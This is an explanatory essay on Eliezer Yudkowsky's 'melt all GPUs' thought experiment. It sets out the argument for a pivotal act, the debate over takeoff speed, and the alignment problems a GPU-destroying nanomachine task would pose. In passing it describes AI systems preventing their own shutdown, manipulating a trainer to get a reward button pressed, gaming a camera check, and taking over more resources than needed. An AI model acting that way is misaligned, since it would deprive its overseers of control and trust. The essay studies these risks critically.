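# The "melt all GPUs" example of a pivotal act

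## The argument that called for a pivotal act

"Melt all GPUs" is a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky used in 2021 and 2022 to show how much the first safe and very capable AI would need to be able to do. In it, the people who control the AI have it build tiny self-copying machines that spread through the open air and destroy the world's GPUs. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that companies use to train and run most large AI models, and in the example they stand for AI hardware in general. Yudkowsky did not propose doing this, and he said so each time he used the example.

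Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and here the term usually means one that can go well beyond it. Alignment means getting an AI to do what its builders intend, without catastrophic side effects. An AGI that destroyed the GPUs would be aligned, at least for that one task, if it then stopped, but not if it also killed the GPUs' owners.

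The "melt all GPUs" example comes from a dispute about how hard alignment is. MIRI published "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations", a series of chatroom logs in which its researchers argued with people from other groups. The first conversation, between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, began on 5 September 2021. Ngo granted that humans would find it very difficult to align arbitrarily capable AIs, but he expected AIs to be doing most of the work by the time it mattered. He asked which AIs Yudkowsky had in mind, and Yudkowsky's reply contained both the argument for a pivotal act and the example.

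### The deadline

Suppose somebody builds an AGI whose design becomes dangerously superhuman if its owners scale it up. Yudkowsky said that, in the best case, only a very few actors would have such a system for the next 3 months to 2 years. By "best case" he meant a world that had resolved many of its other social difficulties. While the group is that small, its members can still decide not to push their systems to the level at which they kill everyone.

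When the period ends, too many actors hold code that will destroy the world once somebody turns up its "intelligence dial". Ngo asked what turning the dial meant in practice. Yudkowsky answered that it meant running the program with larger bounds on its loops, over more GPUs. On this view, a careless rival with the code and enough chips can turn a tolerable AGI into a lethal one without any new ideas.

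So if humanity is to survive, the first actor or actors to build an AGI must use it during the interval, while nobody else has one, to make sure that the catastrophe never comes. They need the AGI because if unaided people could do the job, they could do it today, and Yudkowsky knew of no way for them to do so. The builders therefore need a pivotal act, something they can do with an AGI that is powerful enough to "flip the gameboard". They have to find the least dangerous, most easily aligned act of this kind, and then align the AGI well enough that it carries out the act without killing everybody. Yudkowsky added that every act strong enough to qualify lies outside the Overton window, the range of publicly acceptable proposals, which is partly why he illustrated the point with an act he rejected.

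Ngo's written summary a few days later reduced this to three things the first builder of AGI must do: align it to some extent, avoid scaling it past the point where the alignment techniques fail, and carry out an act that keeps others from scaling theirs to that level. Yudkowsky accepted the structure but objected to Ngo's claim that alignment techniques "will not" be good enough. He wanted to add "on our current trajectory" because he was describing where present efforts were heading (well over an order of magnitude short of survival, by his estimate) and did not regard the outcome as fixed.

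Yudkowsky was more specific about the actors in a group chat with anonymous invitees the same month, which MIRI (2021) published on 11 November. He imagined that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, got AGI first. Unless some state stole the code at once, another company would follow within a year. If that company was Anthropic, it might hold back too. But after about two years, the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI research group, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal copies from other intelligence agencies. He did not see how the world could survive past that point.

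One participant objected that nobody wants an unaligned AGI and asked why anyone would build one. Yudkowsky replied that many of the current actors would gladly build it because they think it would be exciting or profitable and do not believe it would destroy anything. Another participant thought the problem sounded like a failure of coordination. Yudkowsky disagreed. He said that unless humanity could act as one mind, a handful of cooperating projects could not stop the next builder, and neither could a handful of major governments unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. He considered the problem technical because they lacked an AGI that they could both trust and use to stop that builder.

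The number of actors matters so much because one defector is enough to wipe out humanity. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of the code has a one-in-ten chance of running it at a lethal level, independently of the others. Humanity's chance of survival is 90% with one holder and 53% with six, and it keeps falling as more actors get the code.

Yudkowsky partly softened this picture in a preface to the published chat. He wrote that Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had reminded him that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, since people who think cooperation is impossible will not attempt it. He added that some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to him the sort who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was pessimistic about what would happen after the technology had spread beyond them.

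### Why waiting and weakness do not help

In June 2022 Yudkowsky put the same reasoning into *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. In point 4 he argues that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Over time, weaker and weaker actors with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power become able to build it. He writes that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, if the powerful actors all hold back together, they only delay the deadline for preventing disaster. Removing the deadline would require a complete halt to both hardware and software progress across the whole Earth. Destroying all GPUs would be a very crude way to halt hardware progress.

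The same point explains why he thinks the deadline is so lethal. Humanity could perhaps cope with a time limit if it had unlimited safe retries on the full-powered system, or with a single try if it had unlimited time, though he calls even these problems terrifying by historical standards. He believes humanity has limited time and also only one try, since the first serious mistake with a dangerous system would leave nobody to learn from it.

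Yudkowsky had also been unimpressed by delay alone in the group chat. A participant asked about stirring up public fear of AI research to make every project harder. Yudkowsky asked how much time that would gain, three months or two years, and what would happen then. The participant pointed out that public hostility to the genetic modification of humans had delayed that research for much longer than three months. Yudkowsky answered that nobody had steered that hostility, that it had blocked good uses along with bad ones, and that it had driven the science into other countries. He worried that officials would use public fear of AI to argue for getting their own AGI first. His answer doesn't refute the participant's point about duration, which is a problem for an argument that assumes delays of only months.

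Point 5 of *AGI Ruin* addresses the hope that builders could stay safe by keeping their system weak. Yudkowsky grants that a system incapable of doing harm is passively safe, meaning harmless whatever it aims at, and he compares it to a sponge. But building such a system would not stop Facebook's researchers, who in his scenario catch up six months later and destroy the world with something stronger. He had earlier called this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. Dangerous competitors thus set a minimum on how powerful the first aligned AGI has to be, and "melt all GPUs" is his rough marker for that minimum.

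The stated length of the interval varies. The 2021 conversations give 3 months to 2 years, while *AGI Ruin* in one place gives six months or three years. Yudkowsky offers no calculation for either range. The argument does not depend on the exact figure, as long as the interval is too short for persuasion, treaties and ordinary politics to succeed.

### The takeoff it assumes

That condition rests on a view about "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to be fast. He told Ngo that the world would probably have roughly human-level AGI for less than five years before it had AGI that could destroy it, though he allowed some chance that he would be surprised. He also expected the capability to be concentrated at first. He doubted that simply enlarging systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would be the first route to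 AGI. He thought something was still missing, and that whoever found it would for a while have a capability others lacked.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued against Yudkowsky on this point in the same series. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano held a "soft takeoff" view that the essential technology already exists in systems such as GPT-3, and that developers will scale it up over the coming decades, with effects that grow gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky held a "hard takeoff" view that nobody yet knows how to build AGI, that its arrival will probably be a surprise, and that it will then very quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

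If Christiano is right, the argument for a pivotal act is much weaker. Many laboratories would advance at roughly the same pace, and no single one would have a tool that could overpower the rest of the world. Governments would also have years of smaller AI disruptions to react to. Proliferation would still be a concern, because powerful AI would eventually reach careless people, but it would no longer follow that the first actor must do something within two years.

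Ngo complained that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default". He meant that if the question is which single feat would save the world, anyone who cannot name one seems to have conceded that the world is lost. Yudkowsky offered to argue the point and called it a major crux, since in his experience many people are optimistic because they assume that safer uses of AGI would be enough. They put the debate off, with Ngo saying that he was unsure about the geopolitics and about the time between near-human and world-ending AI, and that he would rather discuss how minds work. As a result, the premise on which the argument most depends got little scrutiny in the conversation that made the example known.

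### What counts as pivotal

The standard definition comes from *Pivotal act*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky wrote background reading for people working on alignment. The article defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later." Nobody can check effects that far in the future, so in practice people use the explanation later in the article, which says that a pivotal act upsets the current gameboard by settling a win or drastically raising the probability of one.

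The article calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that readers should not stretch it, because somebody will always have a motive to. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher wants to write about self-driving trucks and unemployment because he knows he can finish that paper. He may argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each link may well be real, but the paper is only one small influence among a huge number of others, and a definition broad enough to include it would include everything.

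Two of the article's harder cases show what counts as pivotal. In the first, an AI outputs only machine-checkable proofs of theorems that its operators chose in advance. It might advance mathematics, which might help alignment research, but everyone would still be in the same race, so this AI is not pivotal. In the second, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. They would not have solved alignment either, but a calendar month would give them more than 800 years of work. That changes who is likely to win, so this AI is pivotal in the article's sense.

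The article also illustrates the idea with a deck of cards, dealt until an ace turns up. A red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. Curing cancer is not pivotal either, and a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case. The article's list of potential pivotal acts includes preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, preferably for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage. Melting the GPUs would fall under this entry.

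Until November 2021, "pivotal" applied to any event, good or bad, that would make a large difference in a billion years. The listed examples included both an unaligned AI taking over the universe and ways of preventing that. This made simple questions ambiguous, such as how hard a pivotal act would be, since the answer is very different if destroying the world counts. On 16 November, an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, restricted the term to good outcomes and named the bad ones "existential catastrophes".

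This safeguard on the term's meaning has only partly worked. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon (2022) recalls hearing the term discussed only from 2020 on and seeing it catch on when the MIRI conversations came out, mostly among people who picked it up from context and never read the definition. One commenter on the post complains that people now use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Another replies that a delay can qualify if it comes with a second plan for turning the extra years into a lasting good outcome.

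A third commenter would drop the term. He argues that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding layers of defence throughout the system, not through one heroic intervention, and he expects most AI safety to come about the same way. His opponent in the thread answers that AGI has no close precedent, so a rule drawn from other complex systems cannot show that AGI will turn out well without a deliberate, decisive step.

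## What Yudkowsky said and why he chose an act he rejected

Yudkowsky gave the example almost as an aside on 5 September 2021, nine minutes into his first chat with Ngo. He had just argued that the first builders of AGI need a pivotal act. He said he usually avoided the problem of the Overton window by picking an act that is strong enough but not the easiest one to align: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs."

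Nanosystems are hypothetical machines built to atomic precision. If they can spread through the open air and destroy a chip, they can probably destroy much else, so most of the difficulty is in the "(only)", which requires them to destroy GPUs and nothing else. Yudkowsky said that this restriction would take "tons and tons of alignment work", because the machines would have to cope with the full complexity of the open world, and that "we should do some other thing instead". He had another act in mind, which he said was easier to align and also outside the Overton window, but he did not say what it was.

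MIRI published the log that November. In a preface, Yudkowsky asked readers not to describe its contents as "Eliezer's main scenario", but to write that he had sketched a hypothetical in a conversation in September 2021. He made a similar request by email to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was summarising the debate for a newsletter. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last log in the series, he explains that he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have emphasised different things if asked other questions. Presenting the GPU example as MIRI's plan therefore contradicts both the original message and Yudkowsky's instructions.

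### How the wording changed

In the comments under the published logs, a reader asked whether Yudkowsky expected the team that melted the GPUs to have a major government behind it. He called the act "unrealistic" and said that this was why he talked about it. If "any children get indignant" at the thought of doing something drastic to save the world, he wrote, he could give them the "child-reassuring reasons" why nobody would do this particular thing. The reason was that open-air nanomachines are a huge alignment problem, "relatively huger than the least difficult pivotal act I can currently see". He added that he did not see how anyone would realistically get into a position to carry out such an act, even with the alignment problem solved.

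By June 2022, when he published *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky was writing "burn" instead of "melt". In point 6, he gives "burn all GPUs" as his usual example and rejects it again. He adds that he expects every known pivotal act to stay outside the Overton window. He would tell an outraged listener that he doesn't advocate burning the GPUs, and that it is "a mild overestimate for the rough power level of what you'd have to do". In 2021 he had said only that the power level seemed about right.

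The act also varied. In the September chat, he had the machines melt all GPUs and did not say what would happen when factories made more. In a comment that November, he described machines that melt the "GPU farms" and then prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. After *AGI Ruin* came out, he wrote of burning all GPUs in clusters larger than four, preventing new clusters, and dealing with the reaction of existing governments as part of the act. Enforcing a ban takes more power than destroying chips once and stopping, because the team has to keep watching the whole world and keep its own AGI out of other people's hands. Readers who saw only the phrase "burn all GPUs" could easily picture the one-time version.

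No use of the example before September 2021 has been found in MIRI's writing or talks. Yudkowsky's phrase "I usually dodge around this problem" implies that he had used it before, perhaps in unrecorded conversations. Arbital's article on pivotal acts discusses several candidate acts but does not mention GPUs. The *Pivotal act* entry on Issa Rice's reference wiki cites the September chat as the source of the example and gives no earlier one.

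### What he used the example for

Yudkowsky used the example partly to indicate how much power an AI would need. A listener told that somebody must "flip the gameboard" can imagine almost anything, from a persuasive report to the conquest of the world. Destroying the GPUs is more specific. The AI would have to act in every country, against the wishes of the hardware's owners and faster than they could respond. Someone who claims to have a safe way of using AI to save the world can then ask whether their proposed AI could do anything on that scale.

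In his chat with Shah on 6 November 2021, Yudkowsky said he wanted something this concrete because he thought people stay optimistic about AGI by describing it so abstractly that its properties can shift during an argument. When asked how powerful their AI is, they imagine it handing people complete recipes for protein factories that build nanotechnology, and say it is easily powerful enough. When asked how safe it is, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem, and say it is very safe, so they never have to find a single system that is both. Yudkowsky himself would describe the work in detail. A superintelligence that builds nanomachines, for example, sends megabytes of instructions to tiny manipulators that lay trillions of atoms in place. Such a system is plainly powerful, but just as plainly, no human could check what all those instructions would do.

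He also chose an example that would horrify most people to indicate how unacceptable the real act would be to the public. A powerful act need not be unacceptable, since almost nobody would object to a cure for all infectious disease, which would take enormous capability. But Yudkowsky claimed that all the acts strong enough to stop other AGI projects are politically unacceptable, and "possibly even" unacceptable within effective altruism, the movement that provides much of the funding for AI safety. He did not argue for this claim in the chat, and it is open to question. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes making some humans much more intelligent than any now alive. Many people would object to that, but it would probably cause less outrage than destroying other people's computers in every country.

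The example's remaining use was to deflect outrage. In the chat, Yudkowsky said that if anyone demanded "How dare you?!", he could reply, "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that." By his own account, the reply is true, because he thought a better act existed and so had no reason to want this one.

The reply is also narrow, since it rules out one act but leaves open another that is about as powerful and about as unacceptable. Yudkowsky did not hide this. He described the rhetorical device in the same message in which he used it, so readers of that message knew that the denial covered only the GPUs, though somebody who heard just the denial would not. He is more candid about this in *AGI Ruin*, where he calls the example a mild overestimate of what somebody would have to do. That tells the outraged listener that the necessary act would be nearly as big.

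### The act he did not name

Yudkowsky gave some clues to the better act. Ngo first suggested a pivotal act in which AI would make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that this would require an AI to write AI code and to model human psychology "in tremendous detail", and he thought both were more dangerous than engineering nanosystems. He hoped that if humanity survived at all, it would be by running a superintelligence only on engineering nanosystems, though he called even that lethally dangerous.

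Yudkowsky said he would immediately switch to any pivotal act that consisted only of proving theorems, because an AI that did nothing else might be much easier to build safely. He thought an AI that only studied data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would also be meaningfully less dangerous. But he knew of no pivotal act that needed only one of these abilities.

The unnamed act most likely also used nanotechnology, but somewhere easier to control than the open air. Yudkowsky expected the first workable alignment method to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics that the job did not require. An AI designing one machine for use inside a laboratory can ignore much of what an AI finding chips across the planet would need to understand.

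One of Arbital's candidates fits this description. In that example, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and then runs them at high speed. The builders let the AI build molecular nanotechnology but stop it from modelling human minds in great detail, and it works out how to make a brain scanner without simulating whole brains as tests. Nothing shows that this was the act Yudkowsky had in mind in 2021. He and his colleagues did not treat the whole subject as secret, since they published a list of candidates, but he kept back which act he now thought best.

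The reader who had asked about government backing also asked whether Yudkowsky had a plan for telling the people who would need to know about the better act, such as writing about it in some deniable way or having them ask him in private. The reader also asked whether that act had the same political problems as melting the GPUs. If it does, people need to work on those problems in advance, which is hard to do for an act they know nothing about.

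### Why it cannot be the minimal act

By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, melting the GPUs can't be the "minimal" pivotal act, though people often call it that. The builders are supposed to carry out the most easily aligned act that still works. Arbital says the central question for anyone who wants to build a limited AI is for which pivotal act an AI that performs it, and does not do certain other things, would be much safer to build. If the answer were "melt the GPUs", Yudkowsky would have to recommend that act, which he rejects.

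He makes this point himself in a bracketed sentence in point 6. He writes that if the example were not an overestimate, it would be the minimal pivotal task "and hence correct answer", and he could not deny advocating it. His denial is honest only if a less demanding task would also work, so he deliberately chose an example slightly more demanding than the minimum.

However, the example can exceed the minimum in two ways, and Yudkowsky was not consistent about which he meant. In the September chat, he says the power level is "around" right but the GPU plan involves "way too many aligned details". A better act may need an equally capable AI but leave its builders less to get right. In *AGI Ruin*, he says the example overestimates the power level and the level of machine cognition as well. Either reason is enough to support the denial, since a builder choosing between two equally powerful acts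 should still reject the one that is harder to align.

Yudkowsky used the word "mild" about power and cognition. He never said that the example only mildly overstates the alignment work, and his other remarks suggest that it overstates this work by a lot. He said that the GPU plan needs "tons and tons" of alignment work, and that its alignment problem is "relatively huger" than that of the best act he knew. An AI that could melt the GPUs may therefore be a fair guide to how capable the first AGI must be, but a poor guide to how hard it would be to align.

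### What an upper bound can show

The logic is easier to follow with two symbols. Let *G* be the level of capability that an AI needs to melt the GPUs, and let *M* be the level it needs for the least demanding act that would work. If melting the GPUs would in fact stop other people from building a lethal AGI, then *M* can't be greater than *G*:

*M* ≤ *G*

This means that the builders can succeed with an AI at level *G* that they have aligned for one task. They do not need an AI that can run the world or has learned everything humans value. This fits the low standard Yudkowsky sets in *AGI Ruin*, where he says he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He wanted to show that the problem was too hard even when he asked for as little as possible.

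But Yudkowsky mostly uses the example to reject proposals for being too weak, and the inequality alone doesn't justify that. Suppose a method can align AIs up to some level *x*, which is below *G*. The method is too weak only if *x* is also below *M*. If *x* is between *M* and *G*, the method can't produce a safe GPU-melter, but it can produce an AI that saves the world in some easier way.

An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the gap matters. Suppose that, on a scale of capability, the best humans can do without AGI is 10, melting the GPUs takes 80, and a laboratory has a method that works up to 50. If the least demanding sufficient act takes 75, the method is useless for this purpose. If that act takes only 40, the method is enough, and anyone who insists on 80 will reject a working solution. Yudkowsky's claim that the overestimate is mild would put the true figure closer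 to 75 than to 40.

He separately argues that *M* is not very low. In point 7 of *AGI Ruin*, he says that people who want to stop every other AGI project face opponents of roughly their own ability who do not want to be stopped. They therefore need a system that can solve problems they were not close to solving themselves, and he concludes that such a system can't be safe merely because it is weak. In the invented example, this puts *M* above 10. It doesn't show that *M* is near 80, because a system can be well beyond human ability in one important respect and still be far from able to find and destroy every GPU on Earth.

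So the public argument leaves a wide range, and only knowing the act that Yudkowsky withheld would narrow it. The upper end is also unclear, because *G* is higher for a permanent ban on GPU clusters than for a single wave of destruction. A reader who accepts "mild" has to trust him about where the withheld act falls in that range and whether it would work.

### For and against arguing this way

There are good reasons to argue from an act one rejects. The concreteness that Yudkowsky asked for in his chat with Shah is useful even when the example is slightly wrong. A listener who learns that the AI must be able to do something like melt the GPUs knows far more than one who learns only that it must be "transformative". Using a rejected act also shows that the discussion is theoretical. A LessWrong commenter defended the approach for this reason, saying that people interpret any statement about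 policy by what it seems to recommend, so it helps to discuss something the speaker openly does not want done.

A speaker may also have reasons not to give the true answer. In a later chat in the same series, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a similar difficulty with theories of how to build AGI. Yudkowsky's dilemma was that stating a true theory does the world a disservice, while an argument that relies on a false one is unsound. He was not talking about pivotal acts, and the reason he gave for using the GPU example was public outrage, not the danger of giving anyone ideas. Still, the example offers a partial way out of such a dilemma. An argument can safely rest on the wrong act if it needs only an upper limit on the power required, and if the act really does provide one.

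In that chat Yudkowsky also argued that a person who learned any specific facts about the subject would predictably move towards his view. Ngo replied that the opposite had happened to him. He had found it fairly convincing that AI abilities would rise sharply because human abilities once had. Then he looked into the human case and decided that part of the rise came from a sudden change in culture, which AI training would not repeat. Yudkowsky answered that AIs would have other advantages that human brains lacked. The exchange shows why people should not assume that facts they have not seen would support the person withholding them, though it doesn't settle who was right about AI. Somebody who learned what the better act was might decide that it needs much less power than melting the GPUs, or that it would fail.

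Yudkowsky also applies a double standard. He thinks optimists should describe their plans concretely so that the flaws become visible, but he doesn't describe his own preferred plan that way. Critics can examine only the plan to melt the GPUs, and he will agree with their objections because he rejected it for similar reasons. One commenter argued that leaving the preferred act unspecified also undermines the hope of succeeding with a limited AI. If humans can't say in detail what the act consists of, they will have to leave the details to the AI, and an AI that can work those out is no longer very limited.

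The denial is also weak reassurance. Another commenter asked whether anyone had ever been comforted to hear that a speaker didn't want this particular act of war, only something similarly extreme. Opponents of the GPU plan probably object to a small group overriding everyone else, and that objection still applies if the group uses a different machine.

Yudkowsky could have answered part of the criticism without revealing his secret by describing a second act, one he rejected because it fell just short of working, and explaining exactly why it would fail. The two examples would have set upper and lower bounds on the minimum, and readers could have judged whether the gap between them was mild. *AGI Ruin* does mention one act that is too weak, having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, but it is so much weaker than destroying every GPU that almost any estimate of the minimum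 fits between them.

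## What the machines would have to do

How capable an AI would need to be to melt all GPUs depends on what the task involves, and Yudkowsky never wrote it out in full. He came closest in a November 2021 comment, where he described nanomachines that move through the open environment of the Earth's surface, avoid bacteria, harm no people or vital infrastructure, survey the whole planet for GPU farms and then melt them. The AI would also have to design the machines and get them built beforehand, and make them stop afterwards.

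Yudkowsky had worked through a similar task in more detail years earlier. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), he asks what it would take to build an AGI that people could trust to paint every car on Earth pink and do nothing else. An AGI could fail by painting everything that might be a car, or by using white paint under pink light because white paint is cheaper. It could also build nanotechnology that keeps copying itself after the last car is pink. Most of the problems in that article apply equally to an AGI that has to melt chips.

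### Designing and building them

The AI would first have to design a microscopic machine that can move, sense its surroundings, get energy, follow instructions and build copies of itself from whatever materials it finds. It would have to get the design nearly right with little practice. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky points out that nobody can train an AI by letting it fail at nanotechnology a million times, so it would have to apply what it learned on cheaper and safer problems. Its builders would also need its good behaviour to carry over to nanotechnology, and they couldn't test that on the real task beforehand.

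A small error in the AI's aims matters a great deal at this stage because the ability to melt chips is hard to separate from the ability to destroy other things. In his chat with Ngo, Yudkowsky made the comparison that anyone who trains a system to drive red cars well has also trained it to drive blue ones, and can at most hope that it refuses to. He wrote in the November comment that once somebody had machines that could find and melt GPU farms, it would probably not be much harder to have them melt other things, or to threaten to. The builders would therefore have a general weapon, limited to GPUs only by the AI's aims and their own restraint.

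Someone or something then has to make the first machine. In Yudkowsky's usual story, a hostile AI orders custom-made proteins and has an unsuspecting human combine them into a crude factory that makes better machines. An authorised AI could use its owners' laboratory, but it would still have to direct physical work that its owners only partly understand. If its instructions didn't specify how to do this, it might take over more laboratories than it needed or build a second AI to speed up the job. Arbital's suggested safeguard is for the AI to ask its users before developing any new technology or taking control of new resources. This task requires new technology, so the users would have to approve it, and their approval would be an effective safeguard only if they could judge what they were approving.

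### Releasing them and finding the chips

Machines that copy themselves can cover the planet starting from a single machine. Suppose each one weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium. Sixty doublings would turn one machine into about 10<sup>18</sup>, weighing a little over a tonne in total, or roughly 2,000 for every square metre of the Earth's surface. Now suppose that one copy in a trillion has a fault in the part that makes it stop copying. That leaves about a million faulty machines, and if their copies inherit the fault, even one of them could produce a population that doesn't stop growing when it should. The designers would need error correction far better than that of living cells, or a limit on copying that a single fault can't remove.

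The machines would also have to find the chips. A large data centre is easy to spot from its power use and heat, but a graphics card in a cupboard is not. They would have to search basements, ships and military sites in every country. Many of these places have no sunlight, so solar-powered machines would have to carry energy in or take it from the equipment they found. The machines would also need some way to coordinate, or each would have to decide on its own what to destroy.

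Whoever controlled this search would have enormous power, because they could look inside every building on Earth. An AI with slightly wrong aims could use the same information to find the people most likely to interfere. The builders would also have very little room for error, since the first failed attempt would alert everyone who owned a GPU. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice.

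### Telling a GPU from other hardware

Readers of the published logs asked how the machines would recognise their target. One asked whether the plan was to destroy every computer that can do more than 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and how a swarm of nanobots would identify a computer at all. The reader also asked about projects such as SETI@home, which spread a computation over many volunteers' home computers. The rule would also need an exception for humans, since some estimates put the human brain near that speed. The reader did not see why building an AI to follow such a rule would be dramatically easier than solving alignment.

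The same chip can fall above or below a speed limit depending on the arithmetic used to measure it. Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training and less than a tenth as many in standard 32-bit arithmetic. A rule based on a chip's purpose is no easier to apply, because the same kind of chip can draw a video game, process a medical scan or train a language model. The versions of the example that ban only networked GPUs make identification harder still, because a machine on a chip would have to trace the network to find out how many others the chip is connected to.

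The builders could instead show the AI examples and let it work out the category. Arbital illustrates the risk with a story about a system trained on photographs of camouflaged tanks and empty forests. All the tank photographs were taken on sunny days and all the forest photographs on cloudy ones, so the system may learn to recognise sunshine instead of tanks. Similarly, an AI that had mostly seen GPUs in data centres could learn to destroy any hot chip in a rack, including those that run a hospital's records or a power grid.

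One proposed remedy is to have the AI choose a category that is simple but also as narrow as the examples allow. Given 3, 5, 13 and 19 as members and 4, 14 and 28 as non-members, a simple rule is "all odd numbers", while a simple and cautious rule is "all odd numbers between 3 and 19". This caution would protect hospital computers, but it would also spare any GPU that looked unusual, and chip designers would soon have a reason to make such GPUs. For most tasks an AI can safely leave out the doubtful cases, but an AI that has to destroy *all* the GPUs can't, because the act fails if its category is too narrow. Broadening the category too far would destroy things people need to live.

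In *Goal-concept identification*, a short article from April 2016, Yudkowsky treats even a much simpler version as an open problem. He sets aside side effects and all philosophical doubts about what a strawberry is, and asks only how to convey to an AGI "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either". If a person trains the AI by pressing a button whenever it is shown a real strawberry, two goals fit the training equally well: producing strawberries, and getting the button pressed, perhaps by manipulating the person.

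Christiano disagreed with this approach in the comments on the 2016 article about pink cars. He thought most of these problems could become ordinary learning problems, in which a human rejects plans with huge side effects and the AI learns to avoid them. He considered which parts would be hard an empirical question. He also passed on a story of how such learning can fail. Researchers had trained a robot to put a block into a slot, but it learned to hold the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared on camera to be inside. They apparently fixed this by giving the system the positions of the robot's joints.

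Christiano's side of the argument looks stronger now than it did in 2016. Current AI models can recognise a graphics card in a photograph and usually interpret "GPU" as the speaker intends, so conveying the word's ordinary meaning is no longer very hard. It is harder to get a powerful AI to act on that meaning in cases nobody thought to include in its training, when a different reading would make the task easier.

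### Destroying the chips and then stopping

Destroying a chip is probably the easiest step. The machines could ruin one by cutting a few of its connections, which would be safer than melting it because heat could start fires in occupied buildings. A large GPU chip contains about 1.5 grams of silicon, and melting that much takes roughly 4 kilojoules, the energy a 700-watt chip draws in about six seconds. A single tiny machine could not melt the chip, because heat leaks away from very small objects almost at once.

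Avoiding indirect harm to people is much harder. A general rule against harm may miss something, so Arbital discusses AIs that avoid all large effects, in the hope of avoiding the bad ones. An AI told to fill a cauldron, for example, should not do it with a self-replicating robot that goes on to flood inhabited areas. Avoiding all large effects doesn't suit a pivotal act, which is supposed to change the world drastically. The builders would have to exempt the loss of the world's AI hardware, and everything that inevitably follows from it, while still forbidding all other large effects. They would also have to make sure that the AI didn't limit its effects in some perverse way, such as by altering people's brains so that nobody noticed the missing chips.

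The AI also has to consider the job finished at some point. It can never be certain that it has found every GPU, so an AI that tries as hard as possible to destroy them all always has a reason to search again. It would also have a reason to stop people from making more, and one sure way to do that is to kill everyone who knows how. The article on pink cars calls for "mild optimization", meaning that the AI does the job well and then reports that it is done. It also calls for an abort button that switches off the nanomachines as well as the AI, because nanomachines already released would otherwise keep working after the AI was switched off.

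These steps explain why Yudkowsky can call the act needlessly hard to align and still use it to gauge how much power a pivotal act requires. Designing and building the machines takes most of the engineering ability, but most of the extra alignment work comes from releasing them. The team must define what counts as a GPU and ensure that billions of copies search for GPUs, avoid harming bystanders and stop. A team that used an equally capable AI to make something inside a sealed laboratory would avoid much of that work. However, searching the whole planet also takes a lot of capability, some of which a laboratory act wouldn't need. This fits Yudkowsky's later description of the example as a mild overestimate of the power required.

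### The strawberry task

MIRI already had an example of demanding engineering in a closed setting. The earliest known statement of it is in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), MIRI's transcript of a conversation on Harris's podcast. Harris asked why Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would not keep AI safe. Yudkowsky answered that finding a clever English sentence was the wrong part of the problem to worry about, and that almost all of the difficulty is in getting an AI to "make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level."

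He chose the task because it is clearly physically possible but requires the AI to invent sophisticated biotechnology. It also raises no deep moral question, so nobody can blame the difficulty on disagreements about human values. But the AI could still go badly wrong. It might build other superintelligences to help, prevent anyone from shutting it down, or surround the strawberries with giant fortresses to make as sure as possible that they stay on the plate. He thought the more basic problem was that nobody knew how to give a sufficiently advanced AI any chosen goal at all. Natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes, yet humans ended up with hundreds of other goals, and he expected current training methods to have the same weakness.

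MIRI's later version of the strawberry task adds that the AI must then do nothing else. A LessWrong commenter who defended the task said it resembled the pivotal acts that seemed most promising, in kind and difficulty. The commenter also explained that "nothing else" allows for ordinary effects. Humans could fill a room or a football stadium with supplies, and the AI would pass if it made the strawberries there without steering the wider world. The GPU task cannot be confined to one place like this, because the GPUs are all over the planet.

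Two of Yudkowsky's statements about these tasks are also hard to reconcile. In 2018 he estimated that getting the two strawberries without destroying the universe was "90% of the work, if not 99%". If that is right, all other alignment work adds at most about a ninth to the difficulty of the strawberry task. In 2021 he said that melting the GPUs posed a hugely greater alignment problem than the best act he knew. Both statements can be true only if that act is far easier to align than the strawberry task, or if he was speaking loosely in one case. The 2018 percentages are probably the weaker evidence, because they come from a remark in a podcast.

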